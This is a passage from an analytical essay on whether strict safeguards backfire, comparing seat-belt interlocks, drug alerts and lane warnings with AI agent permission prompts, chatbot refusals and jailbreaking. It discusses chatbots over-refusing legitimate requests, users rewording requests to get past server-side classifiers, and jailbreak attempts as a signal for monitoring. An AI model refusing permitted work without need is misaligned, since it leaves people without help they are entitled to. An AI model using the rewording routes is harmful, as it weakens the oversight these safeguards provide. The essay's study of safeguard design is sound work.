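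The interlock also created new dangers, which the formula doesn't include. Two participants said the car suddenly slowed because its sensors had registered groceries or other objects as an unbelted passenger. Two others thought a sudden slowdown had almost caused a crash.

The strict version did better in a much larger experiment, described by Penn Medicine. Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert for doctors who prescribed warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. They randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to a "nearly hard stop". This blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

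After 57.2% of the alerts in the strict group, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% under the usual procedure. By this measure, the stricter version was about four times as effective. Coverage stayed high because clinicians could not turn the stricter version off or easily take their patients elsewhere.

The university's review board nevertheless stopped the trial after six months, because four patients in the strict group had not received a drug when they needed it. None was harmed. Some patients need both drugs, so the trial's measure of success could not distinguish a prevented mistake from a delayed treatment. Counting an over-refusing chatbot's refusals as successes creates the same problem.

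Flannagan and colleagues offer a larger but less controlled comparison. Cadillac owners could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and chose the seat 90% of the time. Lane warnings were off 38% of the time with the vibrating seat and 71% of the time in the Chevrolet Equinox, which offered only beeps. Both kinds of car collected the same information, so privacy cannot explain the gap, but the two groups of owners may have differed in other ways.

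Drivers in that study switched off the lane warnings increasingly often until they had driven about 10,000 miles, roughly a year's driving. The seat-belt experiments lasted two weeks. A short experiment may overstate how well a strict safeguard works, because people haven't yet tired of it or learned to get around it.

In Yan's experiment with AI agents, which took about 11 minutes, one group of participants had to approve or block every action. For the other group, automatic review handled the eight routine actions and referred only the seven unrequested ones. This second group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the first group's 59.6%. Removing the routine prompts evidently did not make people better at judging the rest.

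The stricter design, which asked about every action, blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions, and the milder design blocked 53.9%. However, participants had to answer every prompt, whereas in real use people switch some prompts off. If they did so for more than about one action in ten (53.9 / 59.6 ≈ 0.90) and left automatic review on, the milder design would block more. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. If the stricter design covered only 75% of actions, it would block about 45% of the unrequested ones. This is only an illustration, because the participants were not programmers and the gap between the two designs may be due to chance.

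Real users look for ways to stop the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them, and only three read the prompts carefully. The paper's alternative reuses a person's earlier consent within set limits, which let 41.9% of the agent's actions proceed without a new prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are important. Because this fatigue was built into the simulation, the results can't show how quickly real people tire.

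None of these experiments tested whether stricter refusals lead to more jailbreaking, and neither did the comparison of refusal styles by Zheng and colleagues.

### Jailbreaking as a warning sign

A company might treat jailbreaking as a sign of bad intent, but that sign is less useful the more harmless people also jailbreak. In this second invented example, one user in 1,000 is malicious and every malicious user jailbreaks. The table shows what would happen among 100,000 users.

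| | 25% of the others jailbreak | 5% of the others jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious jailbreakers | 100 | 100 |
| Other jailbreakers | 24,975 | 4,995 |
| Share of jailbreakers who are malicious | About 0.4% | About 2% |

If needless refusals push many harmless people into jailbreaking, malicious users are harder to find. Cutting the share of harmless users who attempt a jailbreak from 25% to 5% would make an attempt about five times as strong as evidence of malice, and investigators would have about 5,100 accounts to examine instead of about 25,100. A stricter refusal policy can therefore weaken monitoring even if it drives nobody away from the chatbot.

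The 25% is close to the share of weekly users in Grosse and Ebert's British survey who had tried to get refused output. But many of them were curious or wanted entertainment, so refusing fewer legitimate requests might not lower the figure to 5%. The calculation also assumes that every malicious user jailbreaks, but some may get what they want with an innocent-sounding question. If only half of malicious users jailbreak, the malicious shares fall to about 0.2% and 1%.

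Even if 2% of jailbreakers are malicious, a jailbreak could justify a closer look at what the user asked for, but not a ban or a call to the police. Grosse and Ebert also found that people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to jailbreak them, so automatic penalties would fall heavily on knowledgeable users.

### From the older cases to AI

People who expect intrusive AI safeguards to backfire often reason from older technology. Their argument has three premises:

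1. The safeguard works only if people cooperate with it.
2. Making it more intrusive reduces their cooperation.
3. The protection lost through reduced cooperation exceeds the protection gained.

If all three are true, the more intrusive version protects less.

There is good evidence that safeguards need their users' cooperation. Residents can unplug a mattress, nurses can scan a copied wristband and programmers can turn off their prompts. People can also refuse a safeguard before it is in place. *The SERENADE project* (2025), an Italian study that uses home sensors to look for signs of cognitive decline, has no cameras or microphones, but only 30% of the people invited agreed to take part. Workplace monitoring needs less cooperation, because an employer can record what employees do on its computers even if they object.

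The evidence that intrusion reduces cooperation is stronger for restrictions and interruptions than for observation. Drivers got around the speed-limiting interlock more than the reminders, and the Equinox's beeps and the programmers' prompts drove people away without exposing anything private. *The SERENADE project* reports that some people considered the sensors a violation of privacy or did not want guests to know about them, and that many refused to share their location outdoors. But the project did not offer anyone a less intrusive version, and the older adults in the American Midwest who lived with motion sensors for years were mostly untroubled.

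Devices may also go unused for reasons unrelated to intrusion. Zhao, Xu and Cheng (2026) examined why fall sensors go unused, unplugged or abandoned in Hefei, a Chinese city that adopted them early. They argue that earlier research focused on the devices and on older people's attitudes, and neglected how local programmes worked, whether anyone nearby could respond and how homes were laid out. A less intrusive sensor would still do little good if nobody came when it detected a fall.

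The third premise is the weakest. The surveillance experiment by Thiel and colleagues supports it most directly. Thiel told Brink News that there was a "strong correlation" between monitoring and misconduct, but the average correlation across studies was very small. The larger experiment by Burbano and Chiles also suggested the opposite. The strict drug alert outperformed the usual procedure by a wide margin, the speed-limiting interlock did about as well as the reminders, and hospital scanners generally reduce errors despite workarounds. The speed-warning figures show that coverage can fall far enough to outweigh better detection, not that it did. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence for each safeguard.

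### How chatbots differ

Chatbot safeguards often protect people other than the user, but scanners and driver monitors do too, so the difference is only partial. It still matters because the formula counts every danger equally. If one request in a million could help kill thousands of people, blocking it may matter more than keeping many other users satisfied.

The safeguards also usually run on the company's servers. Users cannot turn off a classifier that runs there, so it covers nearly everyone who stays, except those who get past it by rewording their requests. People can still leave for a rival chatbot or a model on their own computer, so the loss of protection depends on how many leave and what they switch to. Permission prompts are much more like the older safeguards, because programmers can switch them off in the settings and keep using the same agent.

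The most important difference is that some chatbot users are malicious. Better equipment can persuade an honest nurse to stop bypassing a safeguard, but it won't persuade a fraudster. The closest older case is software that detected theft in restaurants, which reduced misconduct even though the people it targeted had good reason to resist it.

It therefore makes sense to calculate protection separately for different dangers. When someone asks about self-harm or a dangerous mix of medicines, the person at risk is usually the user, and a milder response that keeps them talking may protect them better than a strict one that sends them elsewhere. For help with a biological weapon, protection depends on whether the safeguard covers the few people who would misuse that help. They have little reason to stay with any safeguard, and a strict one protects others to the extent that the alternatives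 are less capable or harder to use.
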